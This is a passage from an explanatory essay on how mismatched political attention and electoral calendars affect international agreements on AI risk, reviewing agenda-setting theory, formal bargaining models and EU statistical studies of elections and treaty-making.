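# Asynchronous political attention and international coordination on AI risk

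## Political attention, policy windows and the problem of timing

Asynchronous political attention occurs when governments that share a problem attend to it at different times, focus on different parts of it, or respond to it in opposite directions. Political attention is the limited time and effort that leaders, legislatures and ministries give to an issue, which outsiders can observe in speeches, hearings, bills and summit agendas. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a likely case. Companies in a few countries build the most capable systems, people nearly everywhere use them, and a system built in one country can harm people in many others. Yet each government takes up AI according to its own news, voters and election dates. It is an open question whether this mismatch hinders international agreement, and how much it matters compared with conflicts of interest.

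The risks discussed here fall into roughly three groups. People can misuse AI, for instance to break into computer networks or to get help with a biological weapon. Systems can malfunction, and in the extreme case, called loss of control, a system pursues aims its operators never intended and they cannot stop it. Widespread use can also harm society even when every system works as designed, for example by displacing workers or making it hard to know which images are real. Governments can respond with joint action, meaning anything they commit to together, from a declaration or a dialogue channel between officials to a binding treaty. A declaration may take a few weeks of drafting and a minister's signature, while a treaty can take years and a vote in every legislature, so a short period of political attention may be long enough for a declaration but far too short for a treaty.

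### Why attention is scarce and short

Politicians have too little time to deal with all the information that ministries, companies, interest groups and citizens send them. It covers hundreds of topics at once, and much of it is slanted. Political scientists use the term agenda setting for the process that narrows these topics to the few on which a government will act. An issue can drop off the agenda because something else has come up, even if nobody has decided that it no longer matters.

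Anthony Downs, an American economist, described in "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972) what tends to happen to an issue once the public notices it. His issue-attention cycle has five stages:

1. The pre-problem stage, when the bad conditions exist but few people outside the field care.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, when the public suddenly notices and expects a quick solution.
3. Realisation of what significant progress would cost.
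4. A gradual decline of public interest.
5. The post-problem stage, when the issue has left the centre of attention, though the programmes it produced may live on.

Downs wrote about US domestic issues from impression rather than measurement. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) quantified the idea by coding 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and mid-1982, counting each time it created, replaced or abolished an agency or office. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks fell at different times: agriculture in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare in the 1960s, energy and the environment in the 1970s. Reorganisation peaked at the same time as public concern or shortly after it.

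They also found that, in the areas where they could make the comparison, activity ran on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it, a pattern Downs had mentioned only in passing. The measure is coarse, since figures grouped by decade cannot show a burst of interest that lasts six months, and for areas that peaked in the 1940s the data cover only seven earlier years. Still, the finding suggests that political attention can have effects that outlast it. A burst of concern can leave behind a standing body, meaning an organisation or scheduled process that keeps working on the issue after politicians have moved on.

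### Policy windows and elections

Political attention alone does not produce a law. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government, the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three largely independent streams. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises them as the recognition that a condition needs a government response (the problem stream), the development of workable proposals (the policy stream), and the surrounding political environment, including elections (the politics stream). A policy window is a short period when the three streams meet, so that officials recognise a problem, a solution is ready, and those in power have reason to adopt it. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a common example of an event that opened a policy window for AI.

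In Kingdon's model, someone usually has to join the problem, policy and political streams. Policy entrepreneurs, who may be people or groups, do this by pushing a prepared solution when a window opens. The solution generally has to exist already. Attention often moves to another problem before anyone has had time to consider options from scratch, and most windows close unused (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). An international agreement is especially hard to have ready, because several governments must have worked on the same text beforehand.

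In Kingdon's account, windows open for two basic reasons: a new problem captures officials' attention, or the politics changes, for example through a new administration or a shift in seats. Some of these changes are predictable. "Regular cycles of various kinds open and close windows on a schedule," he wrote, and elections are the clearest example. A new government opens windows because it brings promises to keep and new people in office. Campaigns close them because legislatures stop sitting, ministers avoid commitments that could lose votes, and foreign negotiators have reason to wait for the result. The electoral calendar, meaning election dates and the campaigns and early terms around them, therefore affects what a government can take on well before and after polling day.

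Howlett's *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows* (1998) compared mentions of six issues in the Canadian Parliament between 1977 and 1992, including acid rain, nuclear power and capital punishment, with the dates of elections, budgets and other fixed events. Mentions rose before elections and again just after them, but the correlations were modest, at 0.25 for mentions six months before an election and 0.21 for mentions after one. Frequent mentions in Parliament also do not necessarily lead to legislation, and a crowded pre-election agenda does not mean that any one issue makes much progress.

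Howlett also looked for windows that open at random, as they might after an accident, and found no evidence of them. He used spectral analysis, which breaks a series of counts into regular cycles. A purely random series would have no cycle stronger than the rest, but all six issues had strong cycles, at intervals from four to thirty months. However, a shock that arrives at random and then fades over several months also produces an uneven spectrum, and Parliament's own timetable could account for some of the shorter cycles. The Canadian data give some support to the idea that calendars shape attention, but they do little to rule out the influence of events.

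### Focusing events

Kingdon called such events focusing events, a term he used loosely enough to include a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed the term in 1997 and has since argued that Kingdon's notion was too broad. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor et al., 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, quotes his definition in full. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare; it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm; the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community; and policymakers and the public learn of it at practically the same time.

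The word "potential" is there because nobody can tell in advance whether an event will affect the agenda. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. US school shootings get intense attention but seldom produce laws, because the issue is bitterly divisive and each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research in which single events tended not to open policy windows, and experience had to build up first, sometimes including the experience of neighbouring jurisdictions.

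Because the harm from a focusing event must be concentrated somewhere, most focusing events will be vivid in one country and foreign news in the rest, which complicates international action. The exception is a shared shock, a focusing event that reaches several governments at about the same time, as the Chernobyl reactor accident did in 1986. Slow harms fit the definition badly, regardless of who suffers them. DeLeo and colleagues denied that COVID-19 was a focusing event in Birkland's sense, since it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts, while *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, published in 2026, treats it as a prime example of a global one. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters for AI because some harms, such as a crippling cyberattack, would be sudden, while others, such as gradual dependence on unreliable systems, would have no date.

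### Two-level games

Kingdon, Downs and Birkland all wrote about politics inside a country. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, linked domestic politics to negotiations between countries. He described a leader as playing at two tables at once, an international one with foreign counterparts and a domestic one with party figures, ministries, legislators and interest groups. Any deal struck at the international table has to survive at the domestic one. Putnam called this ratification, using the word broadly for any domestic process, formal or informal and not necessarily democratic, that a government needs in order to endorse a deal or carry it out.

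A government's win-set is the set of all international agreements that would gain the necessary support at home in a yes-or-no vote. Agreement is possible only where the win-sets of all the parties overlap, so larger win-sets make a deal more likely, other things being equal. But a large win-set also weakens a negotiator's position, because the other side can push harder against someone known to be flexible at home. Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks an agreement because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get the deal approved at home. Fear of involuntary defection can also make a negotiation fail.

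Timing matters because attention to a danger can change the size of a win-set. Attention can enlarge it by making voters willing to accept sacrifices they would have refused a year earlier, or shrink it by alerting opponents who had not been paying attention. Election timing matters in Putnam's main example, the Bonn summit of 1978, although he did not build his theory around attention. At Bonn, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised efforts towards 7 percent growth, and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices. In each country, a minority inside government already wanted the policy and used foreign pressure to get it. Some German officials wanted the stimulus partly because of the elections due in 1980, and President Carter's domestic advisers got the painful oil decision postponed until after the American election that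 year.

The Bonn summit suggests that governments can coordinate without paying attention to the same issue at the same time. The German debate was about stimulus and the American one about energy, and this difference made a package deal possible. Germany and Japan had irrevocably enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, and nearly all the pledges were eventually kept. However, Bonn was a single success among close allies, and their leaders met in person.

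### The hypothesis, in five claims

The hypothesis that asynchronous attention hinders joint action on AI risk combines five claims, and each of them could turn out false while the others hold:

1. Governments need political attention in order to act. This fails if officials can conclude useful agreements with hardly anyone watching.
2. That attention is brief. This fails if AI stays high on agendas for years on end.
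3. Local events and electoral calendars set its timing. This fails if worldwide events, such as the release of a new AI model, do most of the work.
4. Policy windows therefore open at different times in different countries. This can fail even if the timing is local, because long windows will overlap anyway.
5. Joint action needs the windows to overlap. This fails if governments can commit one after another, as when a treaty stays open for later signatures.

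How often countries' policy windows overlap depends heavily on whether the same events open them. Suppose that a window for AI policy is open a quarter of the time in each country, and that the windows open independently. Two countries would then have theirs open together one-sixteenth of the time, or about three weeks a year. Five countries would all have theirs open together about one-thousandth of the time, or less than nine hours a year. If the same events opened the windows in all five, they would be open together a quarter of the time. Real countries lie somewhere between these extremes, and nobody can work out where from theory.

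The studies above support the claims unevenly. They give decent reason to think that attention matters and tends to fade. Howlett's work is evidence that calendars shape its timing in one country. Peters and Hogwood found that attention to different issues peaked at different times within the United States, but this does not show whether attention to the same issue peaks at different times in different countries. This gap is not specific to AI. Howlett and Goetz (2014), in the *Introduction* to a set of articles on time in public administration, remarked that political scientists refer to timing constantly but seldom treat it systematically.

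"Asynchronous" also covers more than dates. The mismatch can be one of time, subject or direction:

- **Time.** Britain and South Korea co-hosted an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and on its second day Britain's prime minister called a general election.
- **Subject.** In 2023 China's new rules for generative AI dealt largely with what such services may say to the public, while Britain organised a summit about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.
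- **Direction.** In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, less than two weeks before the first bans in the European Union's AI Act took effect.

Mismatches in time, subject and direction probably do different kinds of damage. A mismatch in time may resolve itself if someone preserves the draft until the other side is ready. A mismatch in subject can even help, as it did at Bonn, provided each side has something the other wants. A mismatch in direction is the hardest to interpret, because governments moving in opposite directions may be paying attention to AI at the same time but disagreeing about it.

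The main rival explanation is that conflicting interests block agreement whatever the timing. AI promises economic and military advantage. A government whose companies lead has reason to refuse limits, one that is behind has reason to suspect that limits would keep it there, and both have reason to fear that the other would cheat. In Putnam's terms, their win-sets would not overlap on any date. His example is the long negotiation between Britain and Argentina before the Falklands war of 1982, where the initial win-sets did not overlap at all. Better-aligned elections would probably not have changed that.

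The two explanations are difficult to tell apart because, as Putnam noticed, a government that does not want a deal can blame its legislature or voters and so present a voluntary defection as an involuntary one. It can say "after the election" whether or not the election is the real obstacle. Interests are not fixed either. At Bonn, each government contained a faction that wanted the deal, and anything that changes which faction the leader listens to, including a burst of public attention, changes what the country seems to want.

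The most informative cases are therefore those in which governments did pay attention at the same time. If they were watching the same AI risk in the same months and had a workable text but still failed to agree, timing did not stop them. The timing hypothesis gains support if governments conclude a stalled agreement once their policy windows coincide, and the gains and losses each expects have changed little.

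## Formal models of agreements negotiated under elections

Policy windows that overlap for only a few days are no use to negotiators, who need time to finish a deal. An invented example takes this into account. Suppose that each of n governments has one policy window of W months in every cycle of T months, that the window opens at a random point in the cycle, and that a deal needs L months in a row during which every window is open. The windows then overlap for long enough only if they all open within W − L months of one another. As long as W − L is no more than half of T, the chance of this in a given cycle is

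n × ((W − L) / T)^(n − 1)

Any of the n governments' windows can open first, which gives the factor n. Each of the other n − 1 windows must then open within the next W − L months, which happens with probability (W − L) / T for each.

Take nine-month windows, a deal that needs six months and a cycle of three years. Two governments get a usable overlap in one cycle out of six, or about once in 18 years. Three governments get one in 48 cycles, or once in 144 years, and five would wait some 12,000 years. Nobody should believe the last figure. The odds are much less bleak if the deal is quicker or the windows are longer:

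| Chance of a usable overlap in a three-year cycle | Two governments | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-month windows, deal needs six months | 17% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Nine-month windows, deal needs one month | 44% | 15% | 1% |
| Eighteen-month windows, deal needs six months | 67% | 33% | 6% |

The one-month deal could be a declaration, and the six-month deal is already quick for a treaty.

The 18-year average depends on the requirement that the months be consecutive. If negotiators can set aside an unfinished text and resume work at the next overlap, two governments need about eight years on average to accumulate six months of joint working time. Real electoral calendars also do not restart at random in each cycle. Two countries with fixed terms of the same length overlap either every time or never, while a four-year calendar and a five-year one line up once every twenty years.

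These results depend mostly on the assumption that governments' windows open independently. Suppose that in one cycle out of four a shared shock opens every window within three months. Three governments then get a usable overlap in about 27 percent of cycles instead of 2 percent, and five governments get one in 25 percent. Governments don't need an overlap if they can sign one after another. If a finished text stays open for signature, each government can sign during its own window, and all of them will have had one by the end of the next full cycle, however many there are. But somebody has to write the text while some of the windows are shut, and the governments that sign early have to trust the rest to follow.

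Conflicting interests, like timing, can make the odds of agreement fall steeply with each added government. *The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad 2024), a survey of how domestic politics affects international cooperation, includes a similar calculation about interests. If each country has some fixed chance of gaining from a project, and all must consent, the chance that all of them gain shrinks towards zero as their number grows. With a three-in-four chance for each, five countries would all gain 24 percent of the time and ten countries 6 percent. The difficulty large groups have in agreeing is therefore not, by itself, evidence for the timing hypothesis. Countries with conflicting interests can link several issues or compensate the losers, but neither remedy helps if half the governments are not paying attention.

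### Elections that help a deal and elections that wreck it

In the published models, an approaching election changes what a government wants from a deal, whereas the overlap example treats governments as if they were just waiting for a date. The models are mathematical games in which each player chooses the best move given what the others will do next.

Smith and Hayes (1996), in *The shadow of the polls*, built an early formal model of international agreements negotiated under elections. In their game, a deal lasts only while both countries support it, and the terms reached before an election are the starting point for renegotiation after it. Voters take this into account when choosing between parties. Smith and Hayes worked out when an election leads a government to accept a deal it would otherwise refuse, and when it leads a government to reject one it likes.

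Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018), in *Reelection and Renegotiation*, asked more exactly when elections help. In their model, a home and a foreign government bargain over a joint project and over how much the foreign side will pay, in money or concessions, for home participation. Home voters then choose between the government and a rival party. Afterward, an unforeseen event may change how costly the project is at home. Either government can then propose new terms. If the other refuses, the old terms stand, though the home government can always drop the project.

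In this game, a party hostile to the project can get better terms from the foreign side because its threat to walk out is believable, but it may also walk out when voters would rather continue. Voters want a friendly party when the terms already on offer are generous, because it will preserve them, and a hostile party when the terms are stingy, because it will demand more.

The effect of a coming election depends on who holds office. Suppose a project is worth 8 to the foreign government and costs the home government 10. It loses 2 overall, so ordinarily the two governments would not sign. But if an election is near and the home incumbent is friendlier to the foreign government than its opponent is, a generous deal can benefit both governments by making the incumbent more likely to win and the foreign government more likely to keep a partner it can work with. If that is worth more than 2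 to them together, they sign. Buisseret and Bernhardt prove that a friendly incumbent signs such money-losing deals only when the election is close enough.

The pattern reverses with a hostile incumbent. Such an incumbent never signs a deal that loses money overall, and it signs a profitable one only when the election is far enough away, because good terms would make voters feel safe in choosing the friendlier party. Buisseret and Bernhardt suggest that this may help explain the Greek election after the 2015 debt talks. Syriza, the left-wing party that had come to power opposing the terms of Greece's bailout, failed to improve them but still came first.

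The common view that elections end opportunities for agreement is thus right for one kind of government and wrong for the other. If two governments would both benefit from limits on AI and one faced an election in six months, an observer who knew only the election date could not tell whether the chance of a deal had risen or fallen.

Their model also casts doubt on Putnam's point that a negotiator with little room for manoeuvre at home can get better terms, an idea usually credited to the economist Thomas Schelling. The idea holds up well where a legislature has to approve the deal. But when voters decide, a more extreme opposition can become less electable. The foreign government then worries less about having to face it, and may offer the incumbent less. Under some conditions, the foreign government has reason not to rush a deal when the opposition hardens.

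### Hawks, doves and how voters judge a deal

*International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith, 2022) uses the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, from which President Trump withdrew in 2018, as its running example. Its game again has one voting country and one foreign power. The voting country has a dove, who values cooperation more, and a hawk, who values it less. Here the foreign power makes the opening offer, asking for policy concessions (on a scale from 0 to 1) in return for cooperation, and the incumbent accepts or refuses. After the election, the winner can try to renegotiate an existing deal. If there is no deal, the foreign power can make a new offer.

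In their numerical example, the dove would accept concessions of either one third or two thirds on the merits, while the hawk would accept only one third. A hawk who inherits the two-thirds deal can credibly threaten to leave, and the foreign power prefers even a deal with no concessions to no deal at all. So the hawk gets the concessions down to zero. A dove who inherits it has no such threat and is stuck with it. From their figures one can work out how each outcome before the election changes the dove's chance of winning it, if voters look ahead to what each candidate would obtain:

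| Deal before the election | Concessions if the dove wins | Concessions if the hawk wins | Effect on the dove's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | two thirds | one third | down 33 points |
| One third | one third | one third | none |
| Two thirds | two thirds | zero | down 44 points |

A hawkish incumbent does best by leaving the matter open or by signing bad terms that voters trust her to abandon. She may therefore refuse the one-third deal, although both countries would gain from it. If she values office highly enough, she may accept the two-thirds deal. A dovish incumbent loses votes by leaving the matter open or signing bad terms, so he holds out for the one-third deal. Melnick and Smith therefore find, counterintuitively, that hawks can agree to more conciliatory deals than doves.

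The result disappears if voters look back instead, rewarding an incumbent whose deal leaves them better off than no deal. With the same numbers, the one-third deal then raises the incumbent's chance of winning by 14 points if the median voter (the one in the middle, whose support decides the election) is as hawkish as the hawk, and by 39 points if that voter is as dovish as the dove. Backward-looking voters thus give any incumbent a reason to conclude an acceptable deal before the election, while forward-looking voters give a hawk a reason to leave it unfinished. Whether actual voters look back or forward is an empirical question, and the answer could differ by issue. Voters may find it easier to judge a nuclear deal by its results so far than to judge a promise about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

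### Why incumbents like weak treaties

Governments sometimes sign agreements shortly before elections and then fail to carry them out. In *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (working paper 2016, journal version 2020), Battaglini and Harstad explain this as a choice. They had in mind environmental treaties. Countries have signed hundreds of these, mostly without effective monitoring or enforcement.

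In Battaglini and Harstad's model, a home country pollutes and a foreign country suffers. The two countries negotiate a treaty that requires the home country to cut its pollution or face a sanction. The home country then holds an election, and the winner decides whether to comply. A green party is more willing to comply than the median voter, and a brown party is less willing. Battaglini and Harstad call a treaty strong if either party would comply with it, and weak if compliance depends on who wins.

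A hypothetical example shows why incumbents prefer weak agreements. Suppose compliance costs the green party 2, the median voter 4 and the brown party 6.

- With a sanction of 7, both parties would comply, so the treaty gives voters no reason to prefer either.
- With a sanction of 5, the median voter and the green party would rather comply, but the brown party would take the sanction. The treaty wins votes for the green party.
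- With a sanction of 3, only the green party would comply. The median voter would rather pay the penalty, so the treaty wins votes for the brown party.
- With a sanction of 1, nobody complies and the parties again look the same.

A green incumbent will therefore negotiate a sanction of around 5 and a brown one a sanction of around 3, even where a strong treaty would be best for everyone together. When office matters enough to the incumbent, the treaty is always weak. Incumbents also sign some treaties that should not exist, and they promise larger cuts than they would without an election, to make up for the chance that the cuts won't be made. In his later survey, Harstad gets the same result by varying the chance that other countries detect and punish cheating. A government might then prefer patchy inspection for electoral reasons. That would be a further obstacle for AI agreements, which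 are already difficult to inspect.

On this account, the electoral calendar weakens agreements more than it reduces their number. Someone who only counted signed agreements would see plenty of joint action around elections and might wrongly conclude that timing was no obstacle.

Spycher (2024), in *Elections and Political Polarisation*, reaches a rather different conclusion about green governments. In her model, the incumbent negotiates a treaty to cut emissions, the country votes, and the winner decides whether to ratify. If either country declines, both go back to acting alone. Incumbents can write a consensus treaty, which either party would ratify, or a differentiation treaty, which only one would. A brown incumbent can get consensus on its own terms fairly easily, since the green party will usually ratify a modest treaty rather than have none. A green incumbent can get consensus only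 if the parties are close together or if it scales back its plans.

Battaglini and Harstad expect green governments to overpromise before elections, while Spycher expects them to hold back. The difference probably comes from what happens when the next government dislikes the treaty. In Battaglini and Harstad's model, the treaty still stands and the country faces a sanction, so an ambitious text retains some force, whereas in Spycher's model the treaty lapses. One of Spycher's examples, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, fits her order of moves. Vice President Al Gore helped negotiate an ambitious American target, lost the 2000 election, and left the decision to George W. Bush, who did not ratify. The example fits her prediction of restraint less well, and she suggests that Gore may have been using the treaty to position himself for the campaign.

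### Leaders whose terms overlap

The games described so far have an election in only one country. Studying mismatched calendars requires a model in which leaders change on both sides, such as the one in Sahuguet and Conconi's *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation* (2005). Two countries play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains in the short run by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. The countries last forever, but their leaders serve limited terms, which are staggered so that they do not end at the same time.

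Staggered leadership terms can help countries cooperate. Suppose that in each period two countries each get 100 if both cooperate and 90 if neither does, while a country that cheats a cooperating partner gets 110 and leaves the partner with 80. Leaders serve two periods, cannot run again and care only about their country's payoffs while they are in office.

If both leaders enter and leave office together, both will cheat in their last period, whatever happened before. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the period before that, because cooperation would not be rewarded later. Each leader gets 90 in both periods, 180 in all. If the terms are staggered, one country's new leader always faces the other's outgoing one, and a custom can hold in which new leaders cooperate and outgoing leaders cheat. Each leader then gets 80 in the first period and 110 in the second, 190 in all. A new leader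 who broke the custom would get 90, then face retaliation from the other country's next new leader, and end with 180. Staggered terms allow some cooperation, unlike simultaneous terms, because one of the two leaders always has another period in which cheating can be punished. The total is still below the 200 that full cooperation would give.

Sahuguet and Conconi show that full cooperation is possible only if leaders can stand for re-election, because the prospect of another term gives them something to lose. In the journal version, *Policymakers' horizon and the sustainability of international cooperation* (2009), they add that leaders who may or may not be re-elected can find it easier to cooperate than leaders who stay in office forever.

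Conconi and Sahuguet argue that if voters judge mainly by recent performance, leaders may "collude" to get each other re-elected at the expense of cooperation between their countries. As Harstad notes in describing their argument, cheating on an agreement can bring immediate benefits, while the harm comes only after the election. With staggered terms, one leader can tolerate the other's cheating in an election year and expect the same leniency when his own election comes. Conconi and Sahuguet conclude that term limits might then help by removing this temptation. In their model, staggered elections harm cooperation when voters focus on recent performance but allow full cooperation under another kind of voting behaviour, so the model does not show that mismatched elections prevent agreements in general.

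In *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace*, Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2017) applied a similar game to war and peace and argued against term limits. They assume that voters punish leaders who start costly conflicts. Whether peace lasts depends on how much weight leaders give to the next period relative to the current one. With the payoffs above, an autocrat who never faces election needs a weight of at least 0.5 to keep the peace. An elected leader who values office at 20 per period, and whose voters always reward peace and punish aggression, needs a weight of only 0.25.

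A leader in a final term does not face re-election and so needs 0.5, like the autocrat. In a pair of one democracy and one autocracy, the autocrat's requirement applies to both, because an elected leader who expects an attack will also fight.

This model is about war, and applying it to AI agreements is a considerable stretch, but it would bear on China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. China's leader faces no popular election and the American president is in a final term, so neither would be under electoral discipline. Cooperation would depend on their patience and the gains from the agreement itself. Having an American president in a first term would help little, because the Chinese leader's lack of electoral discipline would still limit cooperation.

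### Would simultaneous elections help?

A few economists have asked whether countries would gain by voting at the same time. *Optimum Electoral Areas* (Sapir and Sekkat, 1995) models countries that share an electoral calendar and whose governments manage the economy partly for electoral or party reasons. In the model, two countries have more to gain from a common calendar when each one's policy has large, beneficial effects on the other and when the same economic shocks hit both. The second condition requires shared shocks, which local AI accidents would not be. The study covers macroeconomic policy, not treaties.

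Caleiro, in *On the Electoral Dimension of International Policy Coordination*, complained that the literature had paid little attention to the electoral side of coordination, and almost none to the effects of synchronising election dates. Mallard (2018), arguing for a common European election day, wrote that the EU's Council puts off decisions to await the next national election, and that this happens often because the elections fall at different times. This is a small-scale example of the hypothesis. Council governments bargain permanently inside one institution, so delays could be longer outside it. Governments may also be using the election only as an excuse, of the kind Putnam described.

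Frequent changes of government may even make treaties more attractive. A party that expects to lose office wants future governments to exercise restraint that it would not enjoy exercising itself, and a treaty can bind them. Harstad and Kessler find in *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties* that this motive increases the number of countries that join, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. The standard model, described in Harstad's survey, leaves out such politics and predicts at most three members.

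The effect is largest when most of the benefit from a country's restraint stays within that country, so it would help least with dangers that cross borders easily, such as the gravest AI risks. A government that discounts the future very heavily will be tempted to break the treaty, since its successors will bear the consequences.

### Where the models differ and what they leave out

Two of the models share a result that may seem counterintuitive, which is that bad terms help a hawkish incumbent and good terms hurt one. They differ on what a hostile government does when it faces a close election. In Buisseret and Bernhardt's game it makes no deal, while in Melnick and Smith's it may sign an unfavourable one with the intention of reopening it. In a third model, by Battaglini and Harstad, a brown government signs an ambitious agreement that it does not expect to honour.

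The models variously treat an agreement as a standing offer, a set of concessions or a threat of sanctions. A non-binding AI declaration is none of these. The closest match may be a weak treaty with a sanction near zero, which would not affect votes in Battaglini and Harstad's model because neither political party would comply.

These games mostly represent political attention indirectly. Melnick and Smith include a parameter for salience, meaning how much the negotiation matters to voters relative to everything else. When it is zero, the talks have no effect on the election. Buisseret and Bernhardt find that in this case the governments sign exactly when the project leaves them jointly better off, regardless of who may win or when the election is held. This result fits poorly with the hypothesis, which assumes that governments need attention to act. But the models assume that both governments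 are already negotiating, whereas in practice governments may never negotiate over an issue that no voter cares about. A model that combined scarce attention with electoral bargaining would have to determine which governments enter negotiations, and none of these does.

Most of these models are also of limited use for studying mismatch itself, because Buisseret and Bernhardt, Battaglini and Harstad, Melnick and Smith, and Spycher all treat the foreign country as a single actor with no elections of its own. This leaves out important events, such as Iran's election of the harder-line Ebrahim Raisi in 2021, after the American withdrawal. Melnick and Smith mention his election as a consequence of the talks, but their game has no Iranian voters.

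The simplification to two parties also matters. Buisseret and Bernhardt check their results with more than two, but a coalition government can lose its majority at any time, so its negotiating partners may not know when its window for an agreement will close. Harstad limits his survey to democratic countries, and Conconi and colleagues assume that autocrats are completely secure in office, whereas real autocrats can lose power and have officials and rivals to satisfy.

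The models do not include private companies as players, although companies build the most capable AI systems and an agreement their government signs does not bind them until domestic rules do. Harstad's discussion of lobbying suggests what including them might add. In his example, a government decides each year whether to preserve a forest or let an industry clear it. The defenders have to win every year because the industry only needs to win once. If AI companies were in the industry's position, for example because they cannot recall a system after publishing it, one lapse of attention in one country could be enough for them to win, and a later overlap of countries' windows of attention would not undo it.

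## Statistical studies of elections and treaty-making

The formal models disagree about whether an approaching election speeds up or delays a deal, so data are needed to find out which effect is larger. Measuring this is difficult because negotiations differ and researchers cannot assign elections at random. The European Union (EU) comes closest to a usable test. Its member governments take several hundred joint decisions a year under similar procedures, so researchers can compare proposals pending just before a national election with proposals pending when no election is near.

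*Negotiating under Political Uncertainty* (Kleine and Minaudier 2019) studies how national elections affected negotiations over 14,396 laws that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed between 1976 and 2006. The paper opens with a later example. Before the 2013 German federal election, the Irish government, which then chaired the Council of Ministers (where member governments decide on EU laws), postponed talks on emission limits for cars. The Council adopted the limits soon after Chancellor Merkel's re-election. Germany also has a large car industry, so its economic interests could explain the episode about as well as the timing of the election. Studying thousands of proposals on unrelated subjects gives a better chance of separating the two explanations.

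### The hazard of adoption

Kleine and Minaudier estimated the hazard of adoption, the chance that a proposal passes on a given day if it is still pending. If 1,000 proposals are pending 100 days after the Commission introduced them and the Council adopts five that day, the hazard at that age is 0.5 percent. They used a Cox regression, which compares proposals of the same age to estimate the factor by which a circumstance, such as a coming election, raises or lowers the hazard.

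The study covered 139 elections in 27 EU member states and marked the 60 days before each one. It counted 58 elections as close because the largest party finished less than five points ahead of the second. It classed Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Spain as large states. It controlled for the voting rule, the type of law, the European Parliament's role, the number of member states, the backlog of proposals and the August holidays.

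The table, calculated from their coefficients, shows how much the hazard falls before an election compared with a time when no election is near.

| Coming election | New proposal | 100 days old | 300 days old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, large state | 59% | 36% | 28% |
| Close, small state | 33% | 7% | none |
| Not close, large state | 28% | 15% | 11% |
| Not close, small state | 25% | 19% | 18% |

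The commonly quoted 59 percent fall applies to a proposal on the day the Commission introduces it, when the Council hardly ever adopts anything. Half of all proposals took more than 118 days, and at about that age a close election in a large state lowers the hazard of adoption by roughly a third. Some alternative estimates are similar. Kleine and Minaudier found a fall of 39 percent for Germany, France and Britain when they used opinion polls instead of results to identify close races. When they controlled for economic growth, the fall in large states was 28 percent at every age.

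Their explanation is that a government in a tight race avoids taking any clear position abroad that might contradict its message at home, even on minor subjects. The results for large states fit this explanation well, but those for small states don't, because after 100 days an election with a clear winner slowed proposals more than a close one did.

Kleine (2018), in *National elections in a globalizing world*, reported that the chances of agreement fell by as much as 60 percent in the 60 days before elections to the Bundestag, the German federal parliament. That figure appears to be the estimate for all five large states. The separate estimate for close German elections is a 68 percent drop, which does not fade as proposals age, but it is based on only a handful of elections. German elections also usually fall in September, so the 60 days include August, when Brussels nearly stops work and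 the chance of agreement on a 100-day-old proposal drops by about 94 percent. The regression adjusts for August, but a small error in that adjustment could greatly change the German estimate.

Kleine and Minaudier also compared the effect of elections with that of the Council's voting rule, which earlier research had treated as a main cause of delay. Proposals that need every government's consent have a hazard about 36 percent lower than those that need only a qualified majority. A close election in a large state has a larger effect than this on proposals less than about 100 days old and a smaller effect on older ones. But the election effect lasts only two months, while the voting rule applies throughout a negotiation, so the rule probably matters more over the life of a proposal.

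### Six thousand years of delay

Kleine also estimated that national elections might have delayed EU laws by more than 6,000 years in total. A footnote in the joint paper gives the exact figure as 6,937 years. Kleine and Minaudier subtracted the expected time to adoption at the normal hazard from the expected time at the hazard before a close election in a large state. They then multiplied the difference, about a year and a half, by the 4,731 proposals that were pending during a close election.

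The estimated delay of a year and a half per proposal is far too long. The calculation assumes that the campaign lasts until the Council adopts the proposal, whereas the measured slowdown lasts 60 days. With the hazard of adoption 59 percent below normal, each of those days counts as 0.41 of an ordinary day, so the campaign delays a pending proposal by about 35 days at most. Across 4,731 proposals, this adds up to about 450 years. Some proposals were pending through more than one close election, which would raise the total, but not fifteenfold. For a proposal of typical age, the delay is about three weeks.

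Even a correct total would be hard to interpret. If an election holds up a thousand laws for the same month, the delays add up to 83 years, but everyone waits only one month. The total also weights minor technical decisions and major reforms equally, and it measures a loss only if the laws are beneficial, which Kleine states as an assumption.

A few weeks matter more when there is a deadline, as in Kleine's example of Brexit. In March 2017 Britain gave formal notice that it would leave the EU, which started a two-year countdown. Germany, France and Britain all held national elections that year, and almost a year after the notice the talks had made little progress. She acknowledges that other factors played a part, and divisions within the British government over what to ask for would probably have slowed the talks in any year.

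### Ratifying environmental treaties

EU laws take effect without ratification in each country, but most treaties need it. Cazals and Sauquet (2013; journal version 2015), in *When does cooperation win and why?*, applied the same kind of regression to the ratification of 48 global environmental agreements by 98 countries between 1976 and 1999. They expected rich democracies to delay ratification until after an election, because environmental treaties impose costs on industries that can oppose the government during a campaign.

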